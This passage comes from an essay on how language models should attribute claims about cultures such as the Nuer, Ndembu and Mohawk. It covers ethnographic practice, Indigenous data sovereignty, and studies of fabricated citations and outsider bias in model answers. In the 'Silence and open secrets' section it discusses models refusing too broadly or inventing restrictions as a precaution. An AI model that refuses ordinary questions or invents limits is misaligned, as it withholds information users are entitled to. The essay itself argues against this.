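Some ethnographers tried to show who had made each claim by printing the conversations. Kevin Dwyer built an ethnography around a fairly literal record of his interviews with a Moroccan farmer, so readers could see which question had led to each answer. Vincent Crapanzano's *Tuhami* (1980) describes his interviews with a Moroccan tilemaker who said he was married to a she-demon. Crapanzano argued that the two people in such an exchange work out a version of reality together, although each tends to think he has just gone along with the other's. An ethnographer who then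 writes up "the Trobriand point of view" leaves out his own part in producing it.

Polyphony, or writing in many voices, goes further. The term comes from the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin, who admired novelists such as Dostoevsky for letting characters speak in their own ways instead of absorbing them into the author's voice. Bakhtin thought of a culture as an unfinished argument among generations, professions, factions, insiders and outsiders. If that is right, a book that gives "the Nuer" one opinion on each subject gets the Nuer wrong, even if each opinion was held by some Nuer.

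Clifford found only a few ethnographies that came close to this. In *Birds of My Kalam Country*, Ralph Bulmer and his New Guinean co-author Ian Majnep wrote in separate typefaces. The title page of *Piman Shamanism* lists an anthropologist, a shaman, an interpreter and an editor. The last three were Papago Indians (now usually called Tohono O'odham). Readers can always see where the shaman's statements stop and the anthropologist's generalisations start, although the interpreter and the editor never speak for themselves. Editors can also supply the original accounts long after a book has come out. James Walker published a monograph on the Lakota Sun Dance in 1917, and later editors printed the statements it drew on, by more than thirty named people.

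Victor Turner's work on the Ndembu of what is now Zambia shows how easily a person's voice can be lost, even when the writer quotes generously. Turner's best informant on ritual was a healer named Muchona, whom he compared to a university don. The two were brought together by Windson Kashinakaji, a senior teacher at the local mission school who had begun to doubt the missionaries' teaching and take a sympathetic interest in the older religion. For eight months the three men held what Turner described as a sort of daily seminar, in which Kashinakaji put Muchona's technical terms and village slang into language Turner could follow more easily.

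Turner then wrote the seminar up as a portrait of Muchona, partly because the essay was for a collection of twenty portraits, each of a single informant. In Turner's other writings, Muchona is sometimes a named authority and sometimes just "a male ritual specialist", while Kashinakaji is usually an assistant and translator. So a model that says what "the Ndembu believe" about a ritual may be passing on one exceptional man's thinking, as paraphrased by the schoolteacher Kashinakaji and selected by Turner. Attributing the account only to Muchona would still omit the other two men's parts in it.

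Raymond Firth avoided a mistake of this kind on the Pacific island of Tikopia. His friend Pa Fenuatara told a houseful of people that a spirit had got into his fishing nets and made them slimy. Firth asked whether this was traditional knowledge. Pa Fenuatara said no, it was his own thought, and added with a laugh, "My own piece of traditional knowledge." If Firth hadn't asked, the idea could easily have entered the literature as a Tikopia belief.

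### A view from somewhere

Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued in "Situated Knowledges" (1988) that attention to who is speaking makes knowledge more objective. Everyone sees from some place, with particular eyes or instruments. She called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere "the god trick", and she thought that relativism, which treats all positions as equally good, was another way of performing it. She thought objectivity comes from admitting a limited position and being answerable for what one sees from it. If observers say where they stood, other people can work out what was out of sight, look from somewhere else and compare. Malinowski's best-known book on the Trobrianders is largely about exchanges between men. A reader who knows that has some idea where to look for what is missing, and Weiner found it by studying the women. Haraway thought no position was innocent,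 and she warned against romanticising the view from below.

Attribution also lets readers see which claims depend on the same evidence, which a stated confidence does not. Suppose a model is 70% sure of each of three statements about Nuer religion. If the statements are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If all three depend on whether Evans-Pritchard understood one word correctly, it could be as high as 70%. If a Nuer linguist later shows that he misunderstood the word, readers who know the statements are his will know which to doubt.

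This gives the second view an answer to the charge of condescension. A model should attribute any claim that relies on few observers, whichever people it describes. Most of what historians know about the beliefs of villagers in Montaillou, in the French Pyrenees, around 1320 comes from the register of a bishop who was interrogating them about heresy, so a model should mention that source when it describes their beliefs.

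### Who controls the quotations

People do not gain control of a text by appearing in it. Clifford remarked that although Socrates is only one of several speakers in Plato's dialogues, Plato keeps full control of them. A model that reported the views of Evans-Pritchard, Hutchinson and a Nuer elder would still choose all three and decide who had the last word.

This is true, but a writer's control has limits. Free complained that critics who concentrate on writing turn the ethnographer into an all-manipulating author. Renato Rosaldo did not have that kind of control during his fieldwork in the Philippines. He went to study social structure, but the Ilongot kept telling him stories about their local history, and he filled notebook after notebook with what he considered disposable material. He realised only after he left that the stories were his subject. Long quotations can also preserve things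 the writer failed to understand. Malinowski printed Trobriand spells and myths that he could not explain, and Clifford suspected that Trobriand readers would get more from these than from Malinowski's interpretations. A chatbot's two-line summary preserves much less, but a reader who sees that it relies on Evans-Pritchard can at least ask why Hutchinson is missing.

A name can also make a weak claim sound better than it is. "According to the Oxford anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard" is more impressive than "the Nuer believe", and even a careless traveller's tale sounds more credible with a surname and a date. A model should therefore mention the circumstances that bear on the claim and leave out the honours. It should mention that Evans-Pritchard lacked an interpreter, because that is evidence of how well he spoke Nuer in 1931, and omit his chair at Oxford, which is not.

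Models may also choose the wrong names. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four scientific fields. The typical real reference had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical work in those fields. If models treat anthropology the same way, they will credit Evans-Pritchard far more often than Hutchinson, and hardly ever Wal Duany.

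### When a model does not know who said it

The most practical objection is that a model answering from memory often can't tell where a claim came from, and may invent a source when asked for one. Naser tested ten models that couldn't look anything up. They produced 69,557 references. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% failed a strict comparison with three scholarly databases, and between 9.3% and 23.8% failed a looser one. The rates differ because most of the failures were distorted versions of real works, with a wrong word in the title or a wrong year, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 13 models in computer science and found that between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid.

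Most of the models Naser tested were small, and the strongest current ones probably do better. Neither study covered anthropology, but the pattern across subjects suggests that references about thinly documented cultures may be especially unreliable. Naser's models failed on 27% of references in artificial intelligence, which has a huge literature online, and on 50% in structural engineering, which has much less. Naser also cites an earlier study by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which more than 80% of references were invented for questions about lower-income countries.

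Few people look up a cited book, although anyone could expose a false reference that way. When Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, about 77% of those who review papers said they did not check references thoroughly. Someone asking a chatbot about twins is unlikely to be more careful.

Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents and answers from them instead of from memory, removes part of the problem, but the web addresses the model cites may still not be real. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that between 3% and 13% of the addresses cited by ten search-connected systems had probably never existed. In a second test, across 32 fields, dead links were most common in theology, at 11.4%. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, dead links fell below 1%.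 But the tool only checks that a page exists, so a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the model's claim.

A model may cite a real page that supports its claim even though it didn't get the claim from that page. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by giving small open models a set of documents, changing a fact such as a date everywhere it appeared in them, and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original date had answered from memory. This happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the checkable claims, depending on the model. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of these remembered claims, about as often as to claims they had taken from the documents, even though the altered documents contradicted them. Standard software for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the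 remembered claims.

Without such tampering, memory and document usually agree, and *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that nothing in the answer then shows which one the model used. Asking the model may not settle it. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model might reply: by rereading the document, by judging whether the answer fits what it already knows, or by drawing on some trace of how it produced the answer. Only the last would be evidence of where the answer came from. A model could also remember that the Nuer say twins are birds and correctly cite a blog post that agrees, and the reader would still not learn that the claim goes back to Evans-Pritchard.

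These results are a strong reason not to ask models for full references from memory, but a weaker reason not to ask them whose perspective an account gives, which requires only the observer, the rough date and the position. A model that garbles the title of *Nuer Religion* can still be right that an English anthropologist reported the saying in the 1930s. Repeating a request can help to sort good attributions from bad ones. When Naser gave a model the same request three times, references that came up at least twice were real 89% of the time, compared with 29% for those that came up once. Developers might also train models to remember their sources. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes a method that labels each fact in training with the document it came from, so that the model can later give the label without looking anything up. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counted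 only 25 studies of attribution from a model's memory, compared with 126 of attribution to supplied documents.

When a model cannot name the observer, it can still say that most of what it has learned about a people comes from outsiders, or that it doesn't know who first made the claim. Either is more honest than inventing a name. But attribution will then be vaguest for the least documented peoples, which is where readers need it most.

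The Nuer are an easier case, because so many retellings of the saying about twins mention Evans-Pritchard. A model that followed the second view would answer a question about what the Nuer believe about twins roughly like this: "The best-known account comes from E. E. Evans-Pritchard, an English anthropologist who spent about a year among the Nuer between 1930 and 1936, soon after the colonial government had defeated them, and learned their language while he was there. He reported that Nuer said a twin is not a person but a bird. He explained that twins and birds both belong to God and the air, but I can't tell how much of that explanation came from the Nuer. Many later writers repeat him, so their agreement adds little evidence." Readers can then decide how much to discount his account, though anyone who has never heard of him will find that hard, and the only person the answer names is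 an outsider.

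## The third view: let the community's own accounts lead

The first two answers about Nuer twins differ in manner, but Evans-Pritchard supplied the content of both. On the third view, a model should look first for what Nuer people have said or written about twins, build its answer on that, and tell the reader where to find more. It can fill gaps with outsider sources if it says so. If a community limits who may learn something, the model should sometimes decline to share it. The view relies on deference, which means giving an insider's account more weight because an insider gives it. Its defenders have several arguments, and a reader can accept one without the others.

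### What insiders are placed to see

Feminist philosophers and sociologists, among them Nancy Hartsock, Dorothy Smith and Sandra Harding, developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s. They held that what people can easily find out depends on their social position. They also held that people with little power often understand an unequal relationship better than those who benefit from it, because they have to understand both sides to get by. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as maids for white American families. The maids knew the families' private habits, while the families knew much less about the maids' lives. Most standpoint theorists don't think this advantage is automatic. They use "standpoint" to mean an understanding that people work out from their position, often together, and that some never reach.

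Audra Simpson, a Mohawk anthropologist from Kahnawake in southern Quebec, found a gap of this kind in the literature on her people. The Mohawks belong to the Iroquois confederacy, which outsiders have studied intensively since Lewis Henry Morgan published *League of the Iroquois* in 1851. In *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007), she described these studies as concerned mainly with ritual, procedure and timeless tradition. People in Kahnawake also cared about ceremony, but they connected it with citizenship, rights and who belonged. For more than a century, Canadian law had taken Indian status from women who married non-Indian men and given it to white women who married Indian men. In the 1980s Canada restored the women's status and left each reserve to write its own membership rules. Kahnawake adopted a code that required 50% Indian ancestry, and people argued about it constantly.

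A model trained on the older Iroquois literature could be perfectly calibrated about the ceremonies and name every ethnographer without ever mentioning membership, the subject that people in Kahnawake considered most urgent. Calibration and attribution can't make up for a subject the ethnographers never asked about. This is a strong reason to consult insiders about what matters, but a weaker reason to believe each thing they say, because an outsider who spent 1984 in Kahnawake and listened would also have heard about membership.

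Deference may also correct a bias in how readers weigh testimony. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that prejudice often leads people to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. A model could do something similar without prejudice if it treats claims as more reliable the more often they appear. Wal Duany's one dissertation would then count for little beside the many pages that follow Evans-Pritchard. Nobody can say in general how much extra weight would correct this, and critics of deference such as the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò worry about which insiders would receive it. Quoting Duany as "the Nuer view" would also be unfair to him. The philosophers Leo Townsend and Dina Lupin point out that members of subordinated groups often cannot stop others from treating them as spokespersons.

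Some knowledge may not be available in writing at all. *An Urgent Message on Artificial Intelligence from the Kogui People* (Campbell, October 2026) contains a statement by two authorities of the Kogui, who live in the Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta in Colombia. Mamo Vangelio Moscote Alberto and Saka Rosa Mamatacán Sauna explained that their people never wrote their knowledge down, and that a young man learns it from an old one by doing what has to be done in a particular place. They said a machine could store the old man's voice, but that this is different from the practice. They did not ask outsiders to take this on trust, and added that the Kogui themselves test what a *mamo*, or spiritual authority, perceives by consulting others competent in the matter.

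If they are right, even a model with a complete archive would have to send some readers to the people themselves. Their statement also shows why an insider source needs attribution. It was assembled from the words of two people, and one translator put it into Spanish and another into English. A model that quotes it should say so.

### The harm of speaking for others

*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), by the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff, begins with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who had written about Native women's lives in the first person, as if she were Native. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because they found her books disempowering for Native authors. She agreed. Their complaint would apply even if the books were accurate, because readers who can get their stories of Native life from Cameron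 have less reason to look for a Native author.

Alcoff thought speaking about people was hard to separate from speaking for them, since anyone who describes other people's situation also represents their needs and who they are. Her argument makes it hard to defend a chatbot by saying that it only speaks about the Nuer. But she disagreed with feminists who had concluded that people should speak only for themselves. She thought this could be a way of avoiding responsibility, and that it would have silenced useful speakers such as Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' Maya woman who told the world about the killing of Indians in Guatemala, including in communities other than her own. Alcoff proposed four things for people to examine before speaking, and a model's developer can examine them too.

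1. The impulse to speak. Alcoff wanted speakers to suspect their own wish for mastery. A developer has a commercial reason to want its model to answer everything, and "ask someone else" can look like a fault in the product.
2. The speaker's position and the setting. A remark that twins are birds means one thing at a Nuer funeral and another on a student's phone in Ohio, where it may be just a curiosity.
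3. Accountability to the people described. A Nuer reader can review a bad book. Chatbot answers are mostly private, so Nuer people rarely get to see what a model has told others about them.
4. The effects of the words. The speaker has to consider where they will go and what they will do there.

Simpson, drawing on the Aboriginal scholar Aileen Moreton-Robinson, gives a grim example of such effects. James Cook reported that the people he met in Australia had no form of land tenure. The British treated the continent as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, and Australian courts upheld this doctrine until the Mabo decision of 1992. Cook was wrong, so his case shows only that false descriptions do harm. Cameron's case is better evidence that an accurate description can also do harm, by taking the place of someone else's. *Four Winds, Colonialism, and Gayatri Spivak* quotes the writer bell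 hooks's 1990 description of the attitude behind this: "I can talk about you better than you can speak about yourself." A chatbot's fluent summary can displace a community's own accounts even if nobody holds that attitude. The harm should be smaller if the answer directs readers to Native authors, which is the third view's main recommendation.

### Who gains from the description

Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux writer, complained in *Custer Died for Your Sins* (1969) that anthropologists came to the reservations every summer, made their observations and went home to write books for one another. They built careers this way while the reservations stayed poor. Scholars had called the Oglala Sioux "warriors without weapons", caught between two cultures, and Deloria watched young Indians at workshops learn to explain themselves in such phrases. He thought land and money explained more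 than these theories did. He proposed that anthropologists be required to get a tribal council's permission before studying the tribe, and to give the tribe as much money as the study would cost.

In *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999), the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith set out a way to act on the complaint. She wrote that "research" was probably one of the dirtiest words in the Indigenous vocabulary. She wanted communities to ask who owned a project, whose interests it served, who had framed its questions and who would write it up. She did not want research to stop, and she described many projects that Indigenous people were already running themselves, including the recovery of languages, testimonies and place names.

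Several Indigenous scholars and technologists applied the same argument to AI in 2026. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, gave a workshop on what she called the colonial grab on data. She warned that offshore companies would take Māori data, profit from it, and then sell it back to Māori people on the promise of telling them about their own *mātauranga* (knowledge) and *whakapapa* (genealogy) (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). She compared this to surveyors mapping Māori land before others took it. In *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity* (2026), Niigaan Sinclair, an Anishinaabe columnist and professor, called AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent.

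Krystal Tsosie, a Diné (Navajo) geneticist, spoke in July at a gathering on Indigenous AI at Mila, a research institute in Montréal. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Tsosie gave the example of companies that collect health data from Indigenous communities and develop treatments those communities often can't get or afford. Tsosie wanted samples and data to stay on ancestral lands, and community members to set the research questions. At the same event, participants in a seven-week training programme presented tools that ran locally and kept their data within the community, including a platform trained on cultural knowledge for schoolteachers to use.

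These speakers were mostly talking about who collects, stores and profits from data. Their argument has less to do with what a chatbot should say, since a company could pay a community well and still repeat an outsider's account of it. Craig came closest to that question, because she objected to outsiders telling Māori about Māori knowledge at all. An answer that named a Māori institution and linked to it would at least send some readers and credit back there.

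### Knowledge with rules attached

The last argument is that some communities restrict what others may know about them, and that visitors should follow those restrictions. Simpson called her own way of doing this "ethnographic refusal" and described it as weighing "what you need to know and what I refuse to write in".

In one interview, for example, Simpson asked a man from Kahnawake about the law that had restored the women's status. He had lived there all his life but was not on the membership list, so he couldn't run for the council. He thought his mother might have been one of the women affected. When she asked for details, he kept saying that "no one seems to know". Simpson knew that people did know, because everyone in Kahnawake knew everyone else's situation. She took him to mean that they both knew and should leave it there, so she stopped asking and did not explain his situation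 to her readers either. An outsider with the same tape might well have reported that people in Kahnawake did not understand their own membership rules.

Simpson decided when to stop by asking whether she could write something and still come home, what she was revealing and why, and who would benefit. Her article explains the law, the ancestry code and the quarrel over both, but leaves out the family details. In *R Words*, Tuck and Yang developed her idea into a general approach to research that treats refusal as a form of investigation as well as a "no". They argued that power deserves the harshest scrutiny but people may not. By that standard, a model should readily explain who paid for Evans-Pritchard's research but be much more reluctant to repeat a family's secrets.

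The idea also changes how one reads Cuol's refusal to tell Evans-Pritchard his lineage. Evans-Pritchard treated it as sabotage, but on Simpson's account Cuol was setting a limit, and it is not obvious that an ethnographer, or a model trained on the ethnographer's book, was entitled to ignore it.

### Principles, labels and protocols

Indigenous organisations and their allies have turned these arguments into practical rules. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They cover any data about Indigenous peoples, their lands or their cultures. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four FAIR standards without benefiting the people it describes. First Nations in Canada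 had already set out the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession, after a long history of governments misusing data about them.

Local Contexts, an organisation that Jane Anderson and Kim Christen founded in 2010, provides Traditional Knowledge labels that communities can adapt and attach to recordings, photographs and texts in other people's collections. A community can use a label to give the correct attribution, forbid commercial use, or state that only women should see something or that a story belongs to one season. The Passamaquoddy of Maine, for example, labelled wax-cylinder recordings of their singers and storytellers that an anthropologist made in 1890 and the Library of Congress now holds. The labels show visitors what the community expects but are not usually legally binding.

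In Australia, the usual term for Indigenous peoples' stories, designs, ceremonies, languages and knowledge of land is Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, or ICIP. The lawyer Terri Janke, who is Wuthathi, Yadhaighana and Meriam, argued for protecting it in *Our Culture: Our Future* (1998) and later wrote protocols for people who work with it, covering consent, correct attribution, shared benefits and respect for secrecy. Gul (2026), in *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World*, reminded Australian authors that considering such protocols is part of the writing process. According to EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026), Australian law does not recognise ICIP as a right in itself, though existing laws protect parts of it.

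These rules are meant mainly for archives, researchers and publishers, so the right-hand column below is an inference about what they would mean for a chatbot's answer.

| Instrument | For the training data | For the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | The people concerned decide whether developers may use data about them, and share in the benefits | Follow the community's published wishes about how to describe it, and send readers to its own institutions |
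| Traditional Knowledge labels | Keep each label with its item, and leave out what the community has closed | Pass on the label's terms, such as the right attribution or the proper season, and decline if the label restricts the audience |
| ICIP protocols | Get consent first, and agree on payment or other benefits | Name the particular nation instead of "Aboriginal people", warn before naming the dead where that is the custom, and leave out secret ceremonies |

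Getting permission to use training text doesn't ensure that a model will speak appropriately about a culture. A developer might license every document in its collection and then let the model describe a restricted men's ceremony to anyone who asks. Another might train on text that nobody consented to, yet build a model that names the right nation and respects a restriction. The second developer's model would give better answers, though the developer would satisfy few of the critics of 2026.

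A model also needs information about a restriction to follow it. When it looks up a document, it may have access to the label on the page, but when it answers from training alone, it has usually lost that label, along with the date and the observer's name.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has built language technology under a community's own control. It belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes, and has a large archive of Māori speech from its radio work, which began in 1990. To transcribe recordings automatically, it worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, on a tool that The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes as the first of its kind for the language. The software needed examples, so in 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and volunteers recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku went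 on to develop a synthetic Māori voice and then Papa Reo, a seven-year, government-funded project that aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools.

Te Hiku turned down an American company that wanted to buy Māori speech data. It shares material under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which treats Te Hiku as the data's caretaker, not its owner, and requires that uses benefit Māori. RNZ, the national public broadcaster, published similar terms for work with Te Hiku on archive recordings. They forbid rebroadcast or reuse except as agreed, and provide for a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) reported that Te Taka Keegan at the University of Waikato wanted a synthetic voice that sounded like Waikato-Maniapoto speakers,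 so that young people would hear technology speak in a way they recognised.

In September 2026, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* featured Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer and a Native Hawaiian, on what goes wrong when large companies bring their own solutions to Indigenous languages. Te Hiku shows that a community can control its own speech technology instead. It doesn't show that a community-controlled chatbot would describe Māori culture better, because Te Hiku's tools mostly convert between speech and text. The Māori language also has official status and government funding, while Nuer institutions have been through decades of civil war and have far less money, so supporters of the third view can't simply wait for a Nuer equivalent.

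### Silence and open secrets

A model that follows this view too eagerly could erase a people, just as a model that gets everything wrong could. Someone who asks about the Nuer and gets a refusal learns nothing about them and may not ask again. Researchers have begun to measure this kind of erasure in models. Bad information can also fill the gap. In *AI is distorting archaeology and flattening Indigenous Knowledge* (Pursuit, 2026), Michelle Richards, Michael-Shawn Fletcher and Anthony Romano of the University of Melbourne describe finding an AI-generated picture near the top of a Google image search for "cultural heritage Australia". It showed giant stone heads in a red desert, which never existed. They objected to AI systems reusing Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) without consent, but they also wanted genuine knowledge to stay public. If the people who have that knowledge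 withdraw it, searchers will find fewer accurate sources alongside the fakes.

The third view can meet this objection if the model keeps its refusals narrow and explains them. A reader who is told "The elders of this community do not share the details of this ceremony" learns something true about the people, including that they have elders with the authority to decide. A bare "I can't help with that" might lead the reader to think that there is nothing to know, or that the subject is shameful. Treating everything Indigenous as sacred would also be a mistake. The Kogui authorities said they were not trying to seem mystical or enigmatic, and they published their statement because they wanted people to read it.

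A second objection is that much restricted material has been public for decades, so a model that withholds it protects nobody. But limiting access can matter even after publication. In 1940, Pitjantjatjara men revealed secret religious matters in confidence to the anthropologist Charles Mountford, who later described them in *Nomads of the Australian Desert*. Members of the community went to court in 1976 because they feared that their women, children and uninitiated men would read the book, and the court stopped its sale in the Northern Territory. Copies survived elsewhere, but the men cared most about who read the book, and a copy in a London library threatened them much less than one in an Alice Springs bookshop. A chatbot is available in both places and can explain the difficult passages, so a model that withholds the material can still help keep it from the readers the men were worried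 about.

This reply works for a secret that few people have seen, but much less well for one that has been in encyclopaedias for fifty years. It also requires information about the restriction, which the model often won't have. When a model has good evidence that a community restricts certain details, it can reasonably withhold them and describe the subject in general terms, much as Simpson explained the membership dispute without exposing the man she interviewed. It shouldn't invent restrictions as a precaution. Nothing in the record suggests that the saying about twins was secret.

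A model following the third view would answer a question about Nuer beliefs on twins roughly like this: "Nuer people are the best source on this, and I have learned very little from them directly. I don't know of a published account of twins by a Nuer author. Wal Duany, a Nuer political scientist, wrote a 1992 dissertation on how the Nuer govern themselves, which is a good introduction to Nuer life more generally. Nuer churches and community associations, including those in Nebraska and Minnesota, could tell you what people think about twins today. Outsiders, mainly the English anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard in the 1930s, reported that Nuer spoke of twins as birds because both belong to God and the air. I know of no Nuer objection to sharing this, but a Nuer person might explain it differently." This answer gives the reader a way to find out what Nuer people think now, but nearly everything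 it says about twins still comes from Evans-Pritchard, because the model has no Nuer account of twins to put first.

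## Do models describe cultures as outsiders do?

The second and third views are worth the effort mainly if models do describe peoples as outsiders have described them. Models almost certainly do so for Nuer twins, because almost everything they could repeat on the subject comes from outsiders, but the claim needs evidence for other peoples and subjects. Since 2022, researchers have compared models' answers with those of insiders and outsiders, judged the tone of models' writing, and counted what models mention and leave out. None of the studies below tested a leading model of late 2026, and hardly any covered a people as small as the Nuer.

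### Answering as a member

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They asked whether models could stand in for people in surveys, as some researchers and companies had begun to propose. They doubted it mainly because people usually don't state their identity when they write. A blind woman who posts her opinion on immigration will rarely mention that she is blind, so a model that learns from her post can't connect the opinion with her blindness. Sentences containing the words "blind people" are usually about blind people, and a sighted person may well have written them. These sentences shape the model's answer when a user tells it to speak as a blind person.

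Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering sixteen identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some answered questions as themselves. Others imitated a group they did not belong to, as when a White participant answered as a Black person. In July and August 2023, the researchers gave the same questions to four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open ones) and told each model to answer from the perspective of each identity. For every identity, they collected 100 answers from members, 100 from imitators and 100 from each model, then checked whether the model's answers were closer to the members' or the imitators'. They used six measures of closeness, based on shared words, similar meaning or ratings on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per question for each identity.

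One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. The models were closer to the imitators, by more than chance would explain, in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two questions about politics gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models resembled the imitators in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the effect disappeared because the assigned identity hardly changed the answers. Wang and colleagues did not single out Black or Asian people on either kind of question, although outsiders have written about both groups at great length.

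The result for White people shows that models can describe a group as outsiders do even when the group isn't marginalised. White Americans seldom remark on their own race, so other people may write much of the text that names it. Non-binary and blind people are often debated in public, mostly by people who are neither. If this explanation is right, a model's description of a group depends on who writes the sentences that name the group, and the Nuer should be an extreme case. The explanation could also fit the missing result for Black Americans, if they themselves write much of the text that mentions being Black. But Wang and colleagues did not count how much of the text each group wrote, so this remains a hypothesis.

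They did find some indirect support for it. When they replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to what Black participants had written. Names often appear in text because people sign what they write, whereas a label usually describes someone being written about. When GPT-4 was given the label of a person with impaired vision, its answer on immigration dwelt on not being able to see the crowds at the border, which is roughly what a sighted person might imagine a blind person would think about.

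The models also described the groups as more uniform than they are. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of the five points on the rating scale. When Wang and colleagues raised the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

These results come from four models from 2023, so they don't show how large the effect is in current models. Wang and colleagues expected the problem to last as long as developers trained models to predict web text that doesn't identify who wrote it, but they made no claim about other kinds of training. Impersonating a group is also different from describing it. A model that impersonates a blind person poorly might still report accurately what blind people have said about immigration. Many more users ask a chatbot about the Nuer than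 ask it to speak as one.

### A reporter in Papua New Guinea

*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) gave models a task closer to an ethnographer's. Each of its 4,000 prompts called for the script of an interview between a reporter and a local person. The prompts varied the person's name, age, gender and occupation and were spread evenly over ten countries. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then judged whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider. Wan and colleagues chose o4-mini from several candidates because its judgements agreed best with two human annotators'. The table gives the share of scripts with an outsider's stance for four of the countries.

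| Model | United States | India | China | Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 39.5% | 48.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 20.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 18.9% | 44.8% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0% | 47.7% | 51.6% | 79.2% |

A developer's nationality seems to make little difference. Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, yet both models wrote as outsiders far more often when the subject was China than when it was the United States. All the models except GPT-4o were small.

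Wan and colleagues count this pattern as bias. They argue that a model should take the same stance towards every culture, because one that sides with Americans by default will over-represent American values and make everyone else look exotic. The scripts' vocabulary supports part of this complaint. "Inclusion" and "individualism" were among the most distinctive words in scripts set in the United States, as were "sacrifice" and "devotion" in those for Pakistan and "tribes" and "ceremonial" in those for Papua New Guinea.

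But a model is an outsider in Papua New Guinea. It has never lived there, and visitors probably wrote much of what it has read about the country. If its reporter spoke like a fellow villager, the model would be claiming a standing it doesn't have, much as Anne Cameron did when she wrote about Native women's lives in the first person. It would also have to choose which community to speak from, because Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages and includes peoples who are strangers to each other, such as the Trobrianders and the Kalam. On this view, GPT-4o's 72.5% for Papua New Guinea is acceptable, and its 6.5% for the United States needs justifying, since the model isn't American either.

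Americans wrote a large share of the training text, so the model has learned how they talk to each other. That is a good reason to expect better questions in the American interviews, but it is a poor defense of the low American figure because it hardly justifies the reporter saying "we".

The score does not separate knowledge of a place from membership in it. In Wan and colleagues' examples, the "insider" asks an American about personal choices and self-reflection, while the "outsider" asks people in China and Pakistan about tradition and its conflict with modern life. But a well-prepared foreigner could ask about personal choices, and a local journalist might ask about tradition. A Papua New Guinean reader could reasonably object to a script full of tribes and ceremonies, but the objection would be to the choice of subject, and it would be just as strong if the reporter claimed to be local.

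The difference affects what developers should do about it. When Wan and colleagues had the models criticise and rewrite their own scripts using fairness guidelines, the gap between the United States and the other countries shrank by about 61% on average. Such a gap can close if the reporter becomes an insider in every country or an outsider in every country, including the United States, and both changes improve the score equally. By the argument above, the best script for Papua New Guinea has a reporter who is plainly a visitor but has read enough to ask about wages, schools or last year's election. That script would probably lose marks on the benchmark.

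### What residents call important

In *Cultural Authenticity*, van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) at Google tried to measure for whole countries the kind of mismatch that Audra Simpson found in the older Iroquois studies, between what outsiders wrote about and what mattered to the people themselves. They used a survey of 5,629 adults in thirteen countries from *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* by van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026). One open question asked which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture people considered most important. The team used about 4,100 answers from nine of the countries, leaving out the United States, the United Arab Emirates, and Nigeria and Cameroon, the only African countries in the survey.

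A Google model sorted the residents' answers into categories such as cuisine, customs, and architecture (including landmarks). The team then sent 85 prompts like "Tell me about Japan" to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five times each, and used another Google model to identify the categories in the replies.

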